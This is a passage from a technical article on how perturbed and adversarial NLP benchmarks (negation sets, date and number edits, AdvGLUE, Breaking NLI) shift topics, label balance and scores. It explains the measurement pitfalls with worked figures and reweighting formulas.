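Odd wording could also confuse people. When three annotators labelled items with "and true is true" at the end of the hypothesis, their answers agreed with the recorded label 91% of the time, so the added clause did little harm. Naik and colleagues don't report agreement for the negation set. Hossain and colleagues object that such negations are unrealistic and that a model only has to ignore them.

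Models can learn to ignore one such clause without learning to ignore others like it. Naik and colleagues retrained a simple network on data that included the clause, an approach that others later developed as inoculation by fine-tuning. The network's accuracy on the negation set rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, close to its score on the original items. Its accuracy was only 49.0% when the added clause was "and green is not red" instead.

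### Statistics reported with newer sets

*Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022) presents NaN-NLI, a dataset that tests negations covering only part of a sentence. In "Not for the first time, she felt utterly betrayed", for example, "not" applies only to "for the first time", so the woman did feel betrayed. Truong and colleagues took 48 such premises from a grammar of English and wrote about five hypotheses for each, changing as little as possible.

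Of the 258 pairs, 45.3% are contradictions, 37.6% entailments and 17.1% neutral. Truong and colleagues explain that neutral hypotheses are hard to write with such small edits. They also report that the hypothesis contains no negation in 34% of contradictions, 31% of entailments and 36% of neutral pairs. These shares are similar, so a negation in the hypothesis is little help in guessing the label.

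Truong and colleagues also tested RoBERTa before and after extra training on Hossain and colleagues' MultiNLI pairs. Its F1 score rose from 0.58 to 0.63, but after the training it tended to answer "neutral" when the premise contained a plain "not". Truong and colleagues attribute this to neutral being the most common label in the training pairs. Overall, neutral is only slightly more common than contradiction, at 39.3% against 35.9%. But it makes up 42% to 47% of pairs where the premise is negated and 28% of those where only the hypothesis is. This difference supports their explanation better than the overall figures do. If they are right, a model trained on one perturbed dataset can carry that dataset's label balance over to another.

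CoverageBench-Negate, from November 2026, is a far larger set that language models wrote and largely checked. Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, built it to test search systems. They started from short claims and supporting documents. For each claim, Llama 3.3 wrote a contradicting version, then rewrote the supporting passage to match. In one passage about a child's white blood cell count, "will return to normal" became "often remains elevated". "Negation" here includes antonyms and reversed quantities, so many edits may not contain the word "not".

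Abrishamchian and colleagues report what happened to all 116,842 links between a claim and a document:

- 5.7% dropped out because the new claim clashed with another claim on the same topic.
- 35.9% dropped out because Llama found no passage that supported the original claim.
- 4.2% dropped out because the edit failed.
- 54.2% remained, which gives 63,372 pairs of original and edited documents.

They acknowledge that they did not check whether the links they kept differ from the others. They report the size and type of each edit, along with judgements from a second model, Gemma 4. It judged that 78% of the edits met all three requirements: the document no longer supports the old claim, does support the new one, and is otherwise intact. Two human annotators who rated the same 120 pairs disagreed about the first requirement. One found that the old claim had lost its support in 88% of the pairs,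 the other in 58%.

The test results suggest that the edits also change the wording in a detectable way. Abrishamchian and colleagues compared two search systems based on text embeddings with BM25, an older method that scores a document by the words it shares with the query, allowing for the document's length. Where the edit changed less than 2% of the text, BM25 gave the original the higher score in 83.9% of pairs. The embedding systems did so in 58.1% and 56.3%, not far from chance. BM25 has no representation of what a sentence claims, so the difference in its scores must come from words or length, perhaps because the edits tend to remove words that also occur in the query. Abrishamchian and colleagues argue that only the reversed claim can explain a change in score after such small edits, but this can't be true of BM25.

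### How newer language models handle negation

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on 648 pairs of unfinished sentences. One sentence in each pair contains a negation, as in "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and the other is the same without it. Each pair has two candidate answers, one correct for each version, and the model passes if it gives the correct answer the higher probability.

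The models got 92% to 97% right without negation and 45% to 58% with it. They were responding to the negation rather than guessing, although chance is 50%. Adding the negation shifted the probabilities in the right direction in more than 95% of pairs, but often not far enough. A model that ignored "not" would keep preferring the same answer and score only 3% to 8% on the negated versions. One error was the claim that an animal that cannot fly is a bird.

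Zhou and colleagues traced many of these errors to the models' later layers, where attention (the mechanism that passes information between words) favoured familiar associations. Switching off attention in those layers raised accuracy on the negated versions to between 64% and 69%.

Both versions use the same subject and the same two answers, so a shift in topic or label balance cannot explain this gap. The gap is therefore better evidence of a weakness in the models than a drop on Hossain and colleagues' RTE pairs. But the test allows only an immediate completion, so it doesn't show how often the strongest models of late 2026, which can reason at length before they answer, would make such mistakes.

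## Changes to times, dates and quantities

Changing a date or a number usually alters only a few words, so the edited dataset keeps nearly all of the original's vocabulary and topics. But unlike a synonym, a new year or amount changes the claim being made. The edited text may then be false or impossible to verify, so its original label may no longer be correct.

### One claim, three edits

One claim in the fact verification benchmark FEVER, slightly reworded here, is that *No Way Out* was released in 1997. The evidence supports it.

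| Edit | End of the claim | Words in the claim | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "in 1997" | 7 | Supported |
| Different year | "in 1979" | 7 | Refuted |
| Relative expression | "29 years ago" | 8 | Supported in 2026, refuted in other years |
| Widened range | "between 1995 and 1999" | 9 | Supported |

None of these edits adds a rare string, but edits to quantities can, because random numbers are less common than round ones. For example, "100,000" occurs often in a model's training data, while "423,823" may never occur.

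The label for the relative version becomes wrong as time passes. For "29 years ago", this would happen in January 2027, and a reader who doesn't know when the claim was written can't check it.

Changing the year in a claim tends to move labels in one direction, from true to false, because a claim with the wrong year usually stays false when it gets another wrong year. Replacing a wrong year with a range that includes the right one can make a false claim true, as when "released in 1996" becomes "released between 1995 and 1999".

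A year can also change by accident. *FACTEVAL* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025), a set of edits to FEVER claims, imitates typing errors by swapping neighbouring characters. In the *No Way Out* claim, a swap turned 1997 into 1979, but the label was still "supported". Llama 3 and Gemma correctly answered "refuted", so their answers counted as errors.

### Attacks on fact verification

Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, survey 53 attacks, 38 of which edit or generate claims. For many of them, they list the correct label and the wrong verdict that the attack tries to cause:

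- FiniteSet creates claims that require reasoning about time-dependent events. The claims are supported or refuted, and the attack tries to make the system answer "not enough information".
- SubsetNum creates supported claims that require reasoning about subsets, and aims for the same wrong answer.
- The date attack from *DeSePtion* (2020) rewrites dates using arithmetic, ranges or words, and aims for any wrong verdict. For 1997, these rules might give "two years before 1999", "between 1995 and 1999" and "nineteen ninety-seven".

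FiniteSet changes the system's verdict to "not enough information", but not the true label. Because the attack works in only one direction, a test set made with FiniteSet alone would contain no claims for which "not enough information" is correct. This would give an advantage to a system that rarely gives that answer. Kim and Allan, who created FiniteSet and SubsetNum, also added claims that lack sufficient evidence, to balance the labels.

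True labels in SufficientFacts, another dataset in the survey, shift only toward "not enough information". Its creators deleted parts of the evidence, such as a date, and asked annotators whether the missing part mattered. They changed the label only if most said yes. Models detected missing dates more easily than any other omission.

Writing numbers as words should not affect the label. When Mamta and Cocarascu did this to FEVER claims, BERT's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 81.6%. It fell to 81.4% when they shortened phrases like "do not" and to 81.8% when they spelled out contractions like "don't". These edits have little in common, and many claims contain nothing for them to change. The similar drops therefore probably come from a shared cause rather than a serious weakness with numbers. One possible cause is a formatting step applied to every edited set.

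Claims with dates may also be harder even before they are edited. With a few examples in the prompt, Llama 3 was correct on 57.5% of claims with a date and 68.7% of claims without one. The gap was smaller for Mistral, and Gemma did slightly better on claims with dates in two of three settings. Researchers testing an attack that applies only to claims with dates should therefore compare its results with those on the original versions of the same claims, not with those on the whole benchmark.

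### Relative dates and added arithmetic

*A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) used 3,000 questions based on *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. Each question ended with a year, which the study replaced with an expression like "17 years ago". Six models had to answer from memory.

Llama 3.1 8B answered 26.3% of the questions correctly with absolute dates but only 13.2% correctly in both forms, so it lost half of its correct answers. The other five models lost 28% to 41% of theirs.

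These losses are not drops in accuracy, because a model may also answer some questions correctly only in the relative form. In a separate experiment with 1,000 new questions, Wallat and colleagues report accuracy for each form:

| Accuracy (%) | Command R+ | Gemma 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No date | 30.0 | 20.6 | 27.8 |
| Relative date | 31.9 | 27.4 | 32.3 |
| Absolute date | 39.2 | 35.7 | 42.2 |
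| Absolute date at the start | 40.9 | 35.5 | 43.5 |

Accuracy is 7 to 10 points lower with relative dates than with absolute ones, a loss of 19% to 23%. The same three models lost 28% to 34% by the stricter count. A relative date still improves accuracy over no date, but only by between a fifth and just under half as much as an absolute date does.

The edit also makes the question harder, because the model has to identify the current year $c$ and subtract the number of years $k$ to get $c-k$ before recalling the fact. Wallat and colleagues argue that a good model should do equally well on both forms, since all six models could give the year five years before the current one. But that test involved only an easy subtraction, with no further fact to recall. In 2023, questions about 1987 to 2007 would require subtracting 16 to 36 years, and the standard prompt did not include an instruction to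 work step by step. If a wrong year always led to a wrong answer, getting the year wrong in about one question in four would explain GPT-4's whole drop.

Arithmetic may be only one cause. Articles about an event often state the year, so "2006" may help a model recall what a footballer did that year, while "17 years ago" gives no such cue. The results don't distinguish between these explanations. The larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic raise a similar problem because they can also make the calculation harder.

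Moving the date to the start of the question keeps the same words and requires no extra calculation. On the original 3,000 questions, this raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 points, so the models were not sensitive to every change in how a question presents its date.

Some of the other edits change the correct answer. When Wallat and colleagues moved the year by five, GPT-4's score fell from 43.1% to 17.0%, but they still scored it against the original answer. A model that uses the date should give a different answer if the fact changed in those five years, so part of this fall may reflect correct use of the date. By contrast, they report that Mistral 7B correctly named Nawaz Sharif as prime minister of Pakistan in 1992 but wrongly gave the same answer for 1970, 1995 and 2010.

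### Facts placed in the right and wrong years

Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, test knowledge of dates without adding arithmetic. Their dataset, TimeStress, contains 2,003 well-known facts, each with a start and end date. One statement reads "In 2011, who was the president of the USA? Barack Obama", and another is identical except that the year is 1998. A model passes the comparison if

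$$\Pr(o \mid q, \tau^{+}) > \Pr(o \mid q, \tau^{-})$$

where $o$ is the answer, $q$ is the question, $\tau^{+}$ is a time when the fact was true and $\tau^{-}$ is a time when it was not. Ammar Khodja and colleagues leave out times that overlap only partly with the fact, such as 2009 for Obama, who took office that January. The two statements have the same topic and almost the same words, so neither can explain a failure.

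The five most robust of 18 open models passed 72% to 83% of these comparisons. The best, a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, passed every comparison for only 6% of the facts. Passing every comparison is a strict standard. If a fact involved 270 independent comparisons, a model with a 99% chance of passing each one would pass them all for about 7% of facts.

For facts on which a model passed at least 95% of comparisons, Ammar Khodja and colleagues collected the wrong dates that the model still preferred to a right one. Of these dates, 28% were further from the middle of the fact's period than the period is long. For Obama's eight-year presidency, that would mean a date before 2005 or after 2021. Confusion about exactly when a period started or ended can't explain such errors.

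Specifying a month or a day also caused failures, even though it requires no calculation. If a fact was false throughout 1998, it was also false in November 1998. Yet when one of the top five models made no errors on a fact at one level of detail, it made at least one error at another level in 38% of cases on average.

### Numerical edits with separate scores

Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, edited numbers in real claims from fact-checking organisations. They used six kinds of edit:

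- Numeration writes a number in words ("12" becomes "twelve").
- Approximation rounds it ("1,025 dollars" becomes "about 1000 dollars").
- Range widens it ("25 percent" becomes "between 20 and 30 percent").
- Random replacement uses another number with as many digits.
- Masking hides the number behind "#" signs.
- Negative number puts a minus sign before a percentage.

For true claims, numeration, approximation and range each have a version that keeps the claim true and one that makes it false. The false version of numeration, for example, raises the number by 10% before writing it out. The other three edits always change the label from "true" to "false" in the dataset. Aarnes and Setty checked the edited claims by hand. They never tried to turn a false claim into a true one, because a claim can be false for several reasons.

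The table gives accuracy on edited true claims, with no examples in the prompt. GPT-5, one of the newest models tested, dates from August 2025, so later models may do better.

| Edit | GPT-5, label kept (%) | GPT-5, label flipped (%) | Llama 3.3, label kept (%) | Llama 3.3, label flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeration | 77.0 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 68.5 |
| Approximation | 75.3 | 93.5 | 71.8 | 87.7 |
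| Range | 73.4 | 92.0 | 70.2 | 82.5 |
| Random replacement | | 89.2 | | 91.1 |
| Negative number | | 33.3 | | 62.8 |
| Masking | | 19.7 | | 10.8 |

GPT-5 scored 76.2% on the original true claims, and Llama 3.3 scored 87.3%. GPT-5 therefore seems to improve by 10 to 17 points when numeration, approximation or range makes a claim false. This is mostly because GPT-5 is better at rejecting false claims than at accepting true ones. Its accuracy on the altered claims is 2 to 9 points lower than the 95.2% it scored on the original false claims.

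The largest drops come from edits with questionable labels. A claim that a company earned "#######" dollars doesn't contradict the evidence. A careful reader would probably say it can't be checked, but the models had to choose between "true" and "false". They often filled in the missing number from the evidence and answered "true". They also tended to treat a minus sign as a typing error, as many people would. The score for negative numbers is based on only 51 claims. GPT-5 got 17 of them right, and its 43-point drop is measured from its accuracy on all 260 true claims.

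### Why pooling the two kinds of edit misleads

Aarnes and Setty report separate scores for edits that keep the label and edits that flip it. Suppose instead that someone averaged them. Consider a model that ignores numbers and accepts a share $a$ of claims, whatever the edit. With equal numbers of both kinds, its pooled accuracy is

$$\frac{a + (1-a)}{2} = 50\%$$

for any value of $a$. If it accepts 90% of claims, it scores 90% on the original true claims and appears to lose 40 points. If it accepts half of them, it appears to lose nothing. The drop reflects only how readily the model answers "true", since neither version uses the numbers at all.

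Real models show the same problem. On approximations, GPT-4o-mini would have a pooled score of 75% and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without extended reasoning, 78%. But GPT-4o-mini accepts almost a third of the claims with wrong numbers, while Gemini rejects almost two fifths of the claims that are still true. This difference might matter a great deal to a fact-checking service.

The two kinds of edit also produce different label balances. About 70% of the original claims are false, and the share is the same when the numeration edits keep the labels. When the edits make the true claims false, all 703 claims in the numeration set are false, so a system that always answers "false" scores 100%.

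Scoring true and false claims separately also shows when a model has simply become more sceptical. When Aarnes and Setty added examples of perturbed false claims to the prompt, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning rose from 58.8% to 88.2% on negative numbers. But it fell from 71.5% to 63.1% on the original true claims, and from 61.7% to 54.8% on true claims with a widened range, so some of the improvement probably came from answering "false" more often.

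## Which items survive, and what that does to topics and label balance

A perturbed set can differ from its original in topics and label balance even if no edit changes either, because most edited items are discarded before the final set. One example is Adversarial GLUE (AdvGLUE), which Wang and colleagues published in 2021 with counts of the items lost at each step. It covers five tasks from GLUE, a widely used collection of language benchmarks: SST-2, MultiNLI, RTE, QNLI and QQP. QQP asks whether two Quora questions mean the same thing.

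### How 4,978 items reached the test set

Wang and colleagues built AdvGLUE in six steps:

1. Take the whole development sets of SST-2 and RTE, and a sample of 1,000 items for each of the larger tasks.
2. Attack these items with five methods that change words and three that rephrase sentences. The target models are BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models.
3. Keep an edited item only if it fools all three targets.
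4. Discard it if more than 15% of its words changed. For rephrased sentences, keep the ones most similar to their originals.
5. Show the rest to five crowd workers. Keep an item if at least four agree on its label and that label is the original one.
6. Add items that skip steps 2 to 5, such as template sentences, texts with a web address or an irrelevant true statement attached, and items from other human-written test sets.

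About a tenth of the result became a public development set, and the other 4,978 items are the test set.

The appendix by Wang and colleagues shows where the word-level edits were removed. Each figure is a percentage of the edits that had fooled their target model, averaged over the five attacks.

| Task | Did not fool all three models | Too many words changed | Readers disagreed | Readers chose another label | Survived |
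|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| MultiNLI | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| RTE | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| QNLI | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| QQP | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 4.9 |

Only 5% to 10% of the edits survived with at least four of five votes for the original label. Automatic steps removed 77% to 85% before anyone read them, and readers rejected another 10% to 14%. So few survived mostly because it is hard to fool three models with a small edit. Wang and colleagues conclude that around 90% of the edits changed the meaning or misled people, but nobody read most of the edits that were removed. Invalid edits were still common, since only 29% to 47% of those people read passed.

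The human check also changed which kinds of edit remained. On MultiNLI, readers rejected about 78% of the TextFooler items that reached them, but only 35% of those from TextBugger, an attack that inserts typing errors. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, and a bad synonym may change the meaning in a way that a misspelling does not. The final MultiNLI set has 402 items with typing errors and 69 from TextFooler.

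The mix of edits varies by task as well:

| Task | Items | Typing errors (%) | Other word edits (%) | Rephrasing (%) | Added distractions (%) | Templates and human-written items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1,420 | 13.9 | 37.6 | 14.9 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| MultiNLI | 1,864 | 21.6 | 25.3 | 11.6 | 20.7 | 20.8 |
| RTE | 304 | 14.5 | 40.8 | 15.8 | 28.9 | 0 |
| QNLI | 968 | 14.4 | 32.4 | 16.4 | 22.6 | 14.2 |
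| QQP | 422 | 35.8 | 40.0 | 8.8 | 0 | 15.4 |

A model's scores on two of these tasks therefore reflect different edits as well as different tasks. QQP has no added distractions, because an extra statement could change whether two questions are equivalent. RTE has no templates or human-written items, whereas MultiNLI has many. Half of these come from *Adversarial NLI* (2019), whose test sets contain only items that a model got wrong and people verified. RoBERTa scored 17% on that group and averaged 57% across all five tasks on the embedding-based synonym swaps.

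### What selection does on its own

In AdvGLUE, the effects of selection and editing are hard to separate. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect of selection on unedited texts. They used 18 models as filters. For each model, they trained many weak classifiers on its internal representations of the texts, removed the validation items that enough of these classifiers got right, and repeated the process on the remaining items.

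Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full MultiNLI validation set. When the strongest model was used as the filter, no model scored above 45% on the remaining items, where guessing would score about 33%. Selection alone can produce a drop as large as those that researchers attribute to adversarial edits.

The filtered sets were also biased against the model used as the filter. When models were tested on items filtered with their own base versions, none rose in the ranking of 18, and all but the weakest fell several places. AdvGLUE shows signs of the same problem. BERT scored 93.2% on the SST-2 development set but 33.0% on the AdvGLUE version, well below the 50% or so expected from random guessing. Wang and colleagues had trained this copy of BERT separately from the one they attacked, but it evidently made many of the same errors.

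*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) criticises this kind of selection in general and argues that researchers should improve ordinary test sets instead. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could top their leaderboard just by making different errors from those of the models they attacked. They reply that the errors are widely shared, and point out that ELECTRA, which they didn't attack, averaged 41.7%, below RoBERTa's 50.2%.

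That is good evidence that the items are hard for other models too, but it doesn't rule out that they are especially hard for the attacked models. ELECTRA's average is low because of MultiNLI and RTE, and the model did slightly better than RoBERTa on the other three tasks. T5, which also wasn't attacked, was one point behind RoBERTa on GLUE and almost seven points ahead on AdvGLUE. All these models are now old. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that GLUE was effectively solved within about two years of its release in 2018.

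Selecting items that models get wrong also tends to favor ambiguous ones. SNLI and MultiNLI provide five human labels for each validation item, and Phang and colleagues found that stronger filters left items on which annotators agreed less. Some of the remaining items may be mislabeled.

The human check in AdvGLUE works against this tendency. It requires four of five votes, while SNLI and MultiNLI accept three. On MultiNLI, chance-corrected agreement among readers rose from 0.33 to 0.67. Part of that rise is automatic, because the check removes the items on which readers disagreed. Still, the surviving items may be harder for models than the originals and clearer to people.

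The 15% limit probably also favors longer sentences. Changing one word in a six-word sentence changes 16.7% of it, so no sentence of six words or fewer can survive if the limit applies to the edited sentence alone. In a nine-word hypothesis, an attack can change one word but not two. This may be why the limit removed 39% of the edits on MultiNLI and only 16% on SST-2.

### Whether an edit moves an item to another topic

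The topic mix of a perturbed set can change because edits alter what the items are about, or because items on some topics survive more often. For prediction models in use, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly distinguishes a change in the population from a change in how the model's input features are produced. Representing both changes generally gave better estimates of a model's current performance.

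There is little direct evidence on topics, because hardly anyone seems to have run the same topic model on a standard benchmark and its perturbed version. *LLMTrace* (2025) comes fairly close. It measures how far synonym swaps move the embeddings of human and AI-written texts and finds that both move equally far, but it doesn't test whether their topics change.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2020) found in *EvaLDA* that carefully chosen swaps affecting, say, 2% of a document's words can change much more than 2% of its topic mixture. Their algorithm tries to raise the share of one chosen topic in the mixture that LDA assigns to the document. It tests every similar word as a replacement for each content word, estimates the effect on the topic, and makes the best swaps until it reaches a limit.

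To save time, EvaLDA approximates the share of topic $k$ as

$$\hat{\theta}_k \propto \left(\bar{\varphi}_k\right)^t$$

where $\bar{\varphi}_k$ is the average probability that the topic gives to the document's words, and $t$ is a setting that is normally 4. The power makes small changes grow. Suppose one word in 100 gives way to a word that is ten times as probable under the topic as the average word. The average rises by 9%, and its fourth power by 41%.

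In one 111-word news report about a murder trial, EvaLDA changed "testimony" to "conviction" and "judge" to "prosecutor". Replacing these two words, 1.8% of the text, raised the chosen topic's share from 2% to 13% and its rank from 10th to 4th. LDA uses the whole document to assign each word to a topic, so a new word can also shift unchanged words such as "trial" towards its topic. A human reader would still say the report is about the same trial.

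These swaps differ from those in most perturbed benchmarks. "Conviction" isn't a synonym of "testimony", and EvaLDA picks words for their effect on the topic. The table gives the average effect of promoting a topic in 50 documents from each collection. The research papers average 3,211 words and the news reports 192.

| Documents and limit | Candidates | Places gained | Rise in topic share (points) |
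|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers, 1% of words | Word embeddings | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Research papers, 1% of words | WordNet synonyms | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| News, 2% of words | Word embeddings | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| News, 2% of words | WordNet synonyms | 0.4 | 1.2 |

With true synonyms, the rise is smaller than the share of words changed, even though EvaLDA picks the synonyms it finds that shift the topics most. Synonym swaps that target a sentiment classifier should usually shift the topics less than EvaLDA does, though attacks on short texts often change far more than 2% of the words.

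A test with simulated speech recognition errors changed many more words. In *Topic Model Robustness to Automatic Speech Recognition Errors in Podcast Transcripts*, Fetic, Jordahn and colleagues (2021) applied one LDA model to 587 Danish podcast transcripts and to versions with simulated errors. They compared the two topic mixtures by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the proportions are identical. Similarity fell to 0.91 at the maximum error rate, where every word was subject to replacement, and to 0.51 when they replaced every word with a random one.

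Realistic errors therefore moved the topics about a fifth as far as random words did. Many of these errors only change a word's form, such as "lavet" to "lave" (Danish for "made" and "make"), and the topic model reduces words to their base form anyway. That step would not undo synonym swaps. Podcasts are also long enough that errors can average out, which they cannot do in a 20-word review.

In *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), volunteers labelled AG News texts that an attack had edited to fool a classifier. The labels in AG News are topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The volunteers chose the recorded topic for 77% of the texts, although the attack had changed only 6.2% of the words on average. Some of the mismatches may have existed before the edits, because a story about an oil company abroad could count as either world or business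 news, and the study doesn't report how often volunteers chose the recorded topic for the unedited texts. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that a small edit never affects an item's topic.

### Whether some topics survive more often

Selection can change the topic mix even if every item keeps its topic. Suppose 20% of the source items are about war films, and 12% of those survive the filters, compared with 6% of the other items. War films then make up a third of the perturbed set. When survival rates are as low as AdvGLUE's, a difference of a few percentage points between topics is enough to change the mix substantially.

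*On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024) reports that world news in AG News was very hard to attack, and that many successful attacks on other news made the classifier label it "world". A test set of successful attacks would therefore underrepresent world news. The paper gives no counts by topic, and its attack changes a numerical representation of the text instead of swapping synonyms, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

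Template sentences change the mix of items more visibly. The CheckList tests by Ribeiro and colleagues use sentences about airlines to test sentiment analysis, such as "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it". Wang and colleagues adapted these to films for their SST-2 set, as in "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying". The adapted sentences are about films, as they should be, but real reviews are rarely about how the writer's opinion has changed. Sentences made from such templates account for 158 of the 1,420 items.

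In the other tasks, the templates and human-written items introduce new topics. The CheckList questions for QNLI are about the professions of people called Tony and Marilyn, while an original QNLI item might ask about the population of the Dutch Republic. The numerical items in the MultiNLI set are the algebra problems from Naik and colleagues' stress test. These and the items from *Adversarial NLI* make up a fifth of that set. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) instead studies natural changes of topic, such as from book reviews to kitchen product reviews, because building a challenge set can introduce other shifts as a by-product.

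Researchers measuring the topic mix need to choose the topic model carefully, because some models don't assign every item a topic. BERTopic, which clusters text embeddings, left 27.8% of AG News texts without a topic in tests reported by *TriTopic* (2026). *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) used BERTopic to split a forecasting benchmark by topic and excluded the unassigned items. In a comparison with a perturbed set, excluding unassigned items could hide those that an edit had made hard to assign to a topic.

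LDA gives every text a topic, but the topics change from run to run. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026) ran LDA and BERTopic three times each on 12,747 online posts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical groupings, LDA scored 0.14 across runs and BERTopic 0.87. Training LDA on edited text makes its topics even less stable. In *Topic Stability over Noisy Sources* (2015), LDA found much the same topics only when no more than 5% of the words were replaced by similar-sounding ones.

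### Label balance in AdvGLUE

AdvGLUE's appendix also gives label counts. The table compares its test set with the GLUE development sets.

| Task | Label | GLUE (%) | AdvGLUE (%) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Negative | 49.1 | 41.5 | 0.08 |
| QQP | Not equivalent | 63.2 | 70.4 | 0.07 |
| QNLI | Question answered | 49.5 | 40.7 | 0.09 |
| RTE | Entailment | 52.7 | 40.5 | 0.12 |
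| MultiNLI | Entailment | 35.3 | 37.9 | 0.03 |

These shifts are modest, and smaller than most of the shifts from negation edits. Some of the RTE shift may be due to chance, since the RTE items come from fewer than 300 originals and several may be versions of the same original. Wang and colleagues sampled the added items to match the label balance of the filtered ones, which should have limited the templates' effect. One exception is a group of 57 QNLI items in which a distracting sentence never answers the question. Without them, the share of answered questions would be 43.2% instead of 40.7%.

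Attacks can shift the label balance because they succeed more often on one label than another. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018) describes an attack that used typing errors to lower a small network's accuracy to 20% on negative items and 60% on positive ones. If the network had started at 90% on both, a set of only the successful attacks would be 70% negative. The paper suggests this happens because such a network treats misspelt words as "unknown", and unknown words can be more common under one label. In one collection of emails, 70% of the unknown words were in spam, so typing errors would push a classifier towards "spam".

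The shift in label balance in AdvGLUE is far too small to explain its low scores. By the total variation bound, the shift could lower accuracy on RTE by at most 12 points, and only if a model were always right on one label and always wrong on the other. RoBERTa lost 41 points on RTE. On MultiNLI, the shift could lower accuracy by at most 3 points, but RoBERTa lost 39 points on one half of the data and 50 on the other.

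Templates cause a subtler problem, because each one usually has a single label. In all three of the CheckList tests of time that Ribeiro and colleagues describe for QQP, the correct answer is "not duplicate". A model can pass them by giving that answer whenever a question looks unusual.

Their two negation tests for QQP have opposite labels, which makes such a bias visible. In the first, the questions differ only by a "not", so they are not duplicates. In the second, "a positive person" becomes "a person who is not negative", so the questions are duplicates. BERT failed 18.6% of the first test and 81.6% of the second. A model that answered "not duplicate" about 81% of the time, regardless of meaning, would get nearly the same results. RoBERTa failed 0% of the first test and 88.6% of the second. Either test alone would have given the wrong impression of both models.

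### A set that is 87% contradictions

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, built a set with a much larger shift. They made each hypothesis by replacing one word in a premise from the SNLI training data. For example, they changed a man holding a saxophone to a man holding an electric guitar, which contradicts the premise. Every replacement word also occurs in the training data, so rare words are less of a concern than in synonym attacks. Three crowd workers then checked each pair.

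| Label | SNLI test set | Breaking NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 3,364 | 982 |
| Neutral | 3,215 | 47 |
| Contradiction | 3,236 | 7,164 |

The imbalance comes from the way the pairs were made. An instrument, country or colour can be replaced by many others, and nearly all such swaps give a contradiction. Entailment requires a synonym or a more general word, and there are few of those. Neutral pairs arose only by accident. The total variation distance between the label distribution and SNLI's is about 0.54, so more than half the items would need a different label to match SNLI's balance.

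An invented example shows what this can do to a score. Suppose a model is right on 90% of entailments, 80% of neutral pairs and 60% of contradictions, in both sets. With equal shares of each label, it scores

$$\frac{90 + 80 + 60}{3} \approx 76.7\%$$

With the shares in Breaking NLI, it scores

$$0.120 \times 90 + 0.006 \times 80 + 0.874 \times 60 \approx 63.7\%$$

The score falls by 13 points, although the model is exactly as good at recognising each label as before.

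The shift can also raise a model's score. If the accuracies for entailment and contradiction were swapped, the score would rise from 76.7% to about 86.4%, which could hide a weakness. A system that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4%, higher than any system that Glockner and colleagues tested.

The simplest remedy is to report accuracy for each label separately, since none of the three figures changes in this example. For a single number, one can combine them using the label shares of the original set:

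$$A_{\text{reweighted}} = \sum_k p_k a_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of label $k$ in the original set and $a_k$ is the accuracy on that label in the perturbed set. With equal shares, accuracy is 76.7% on both sets, so the apparent drop disappears.

This reweighting is less precise when a label is rare. Each of the 47 neutral pairs would count as much as about 150 contradictions. If a model is right on 80% of them, that figure has a standard error of almost 6 points, which adds about 2 points of uncertainty to the reweighted score. It is safer here to reweight the other way, by applying the shares from Breaking NLI to the model's accuracies on SNLI. That gives 63.7% for the original set as well, and it relies on SNLI's 3,215 neutral pairs instead of the 47.

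The actual drops were larger than label balance can explain. ESIM, a neural network from 2017, fell from 87.9% on SNLI to 65.6% on Breaking NLI. Even if all its SNLI errors had been on contradictions, it would have got about 63% of those right. With the same accuracy on each label, it would have scored about 68% on Breaking NLI. ESIM did worse than that, and its SNLI errors were surely not all on contradictions.

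Glockner and colleagues also found that ESIM was right on 96.1% of the pairs that swap colours, 25.4% of those that swap countries and 21.0% of those that swap ordinals such as "fifth" and "16th". These gaps probably reflect the number of similar training examples. ESIM got 40.2% of pairs right when the two words had never appeared together in a training contradiction, and 98.5% when they had done so at least 100 times. Label balance cannot explain the gaps, because nearly all the pairs in these three groups are contradictions.

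Reweighting by label does not correct this kind of difference. Leaving out the 663 ordinal pairs would barely change the label balance but would raise ESIM's score from 65.6% to about 69.5%, so the score also depends on how many pairs of each type the set contains.

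## Traces that let perturbed text be recognised

If a classifier can tell perturbed texts from their originals more often than chance, the two sets must differ systematically. This is the idea behind the classifier two-sample test. But the trace, meaning the feature that identifies the perturbed texts, may be unrelated to a model's errors.

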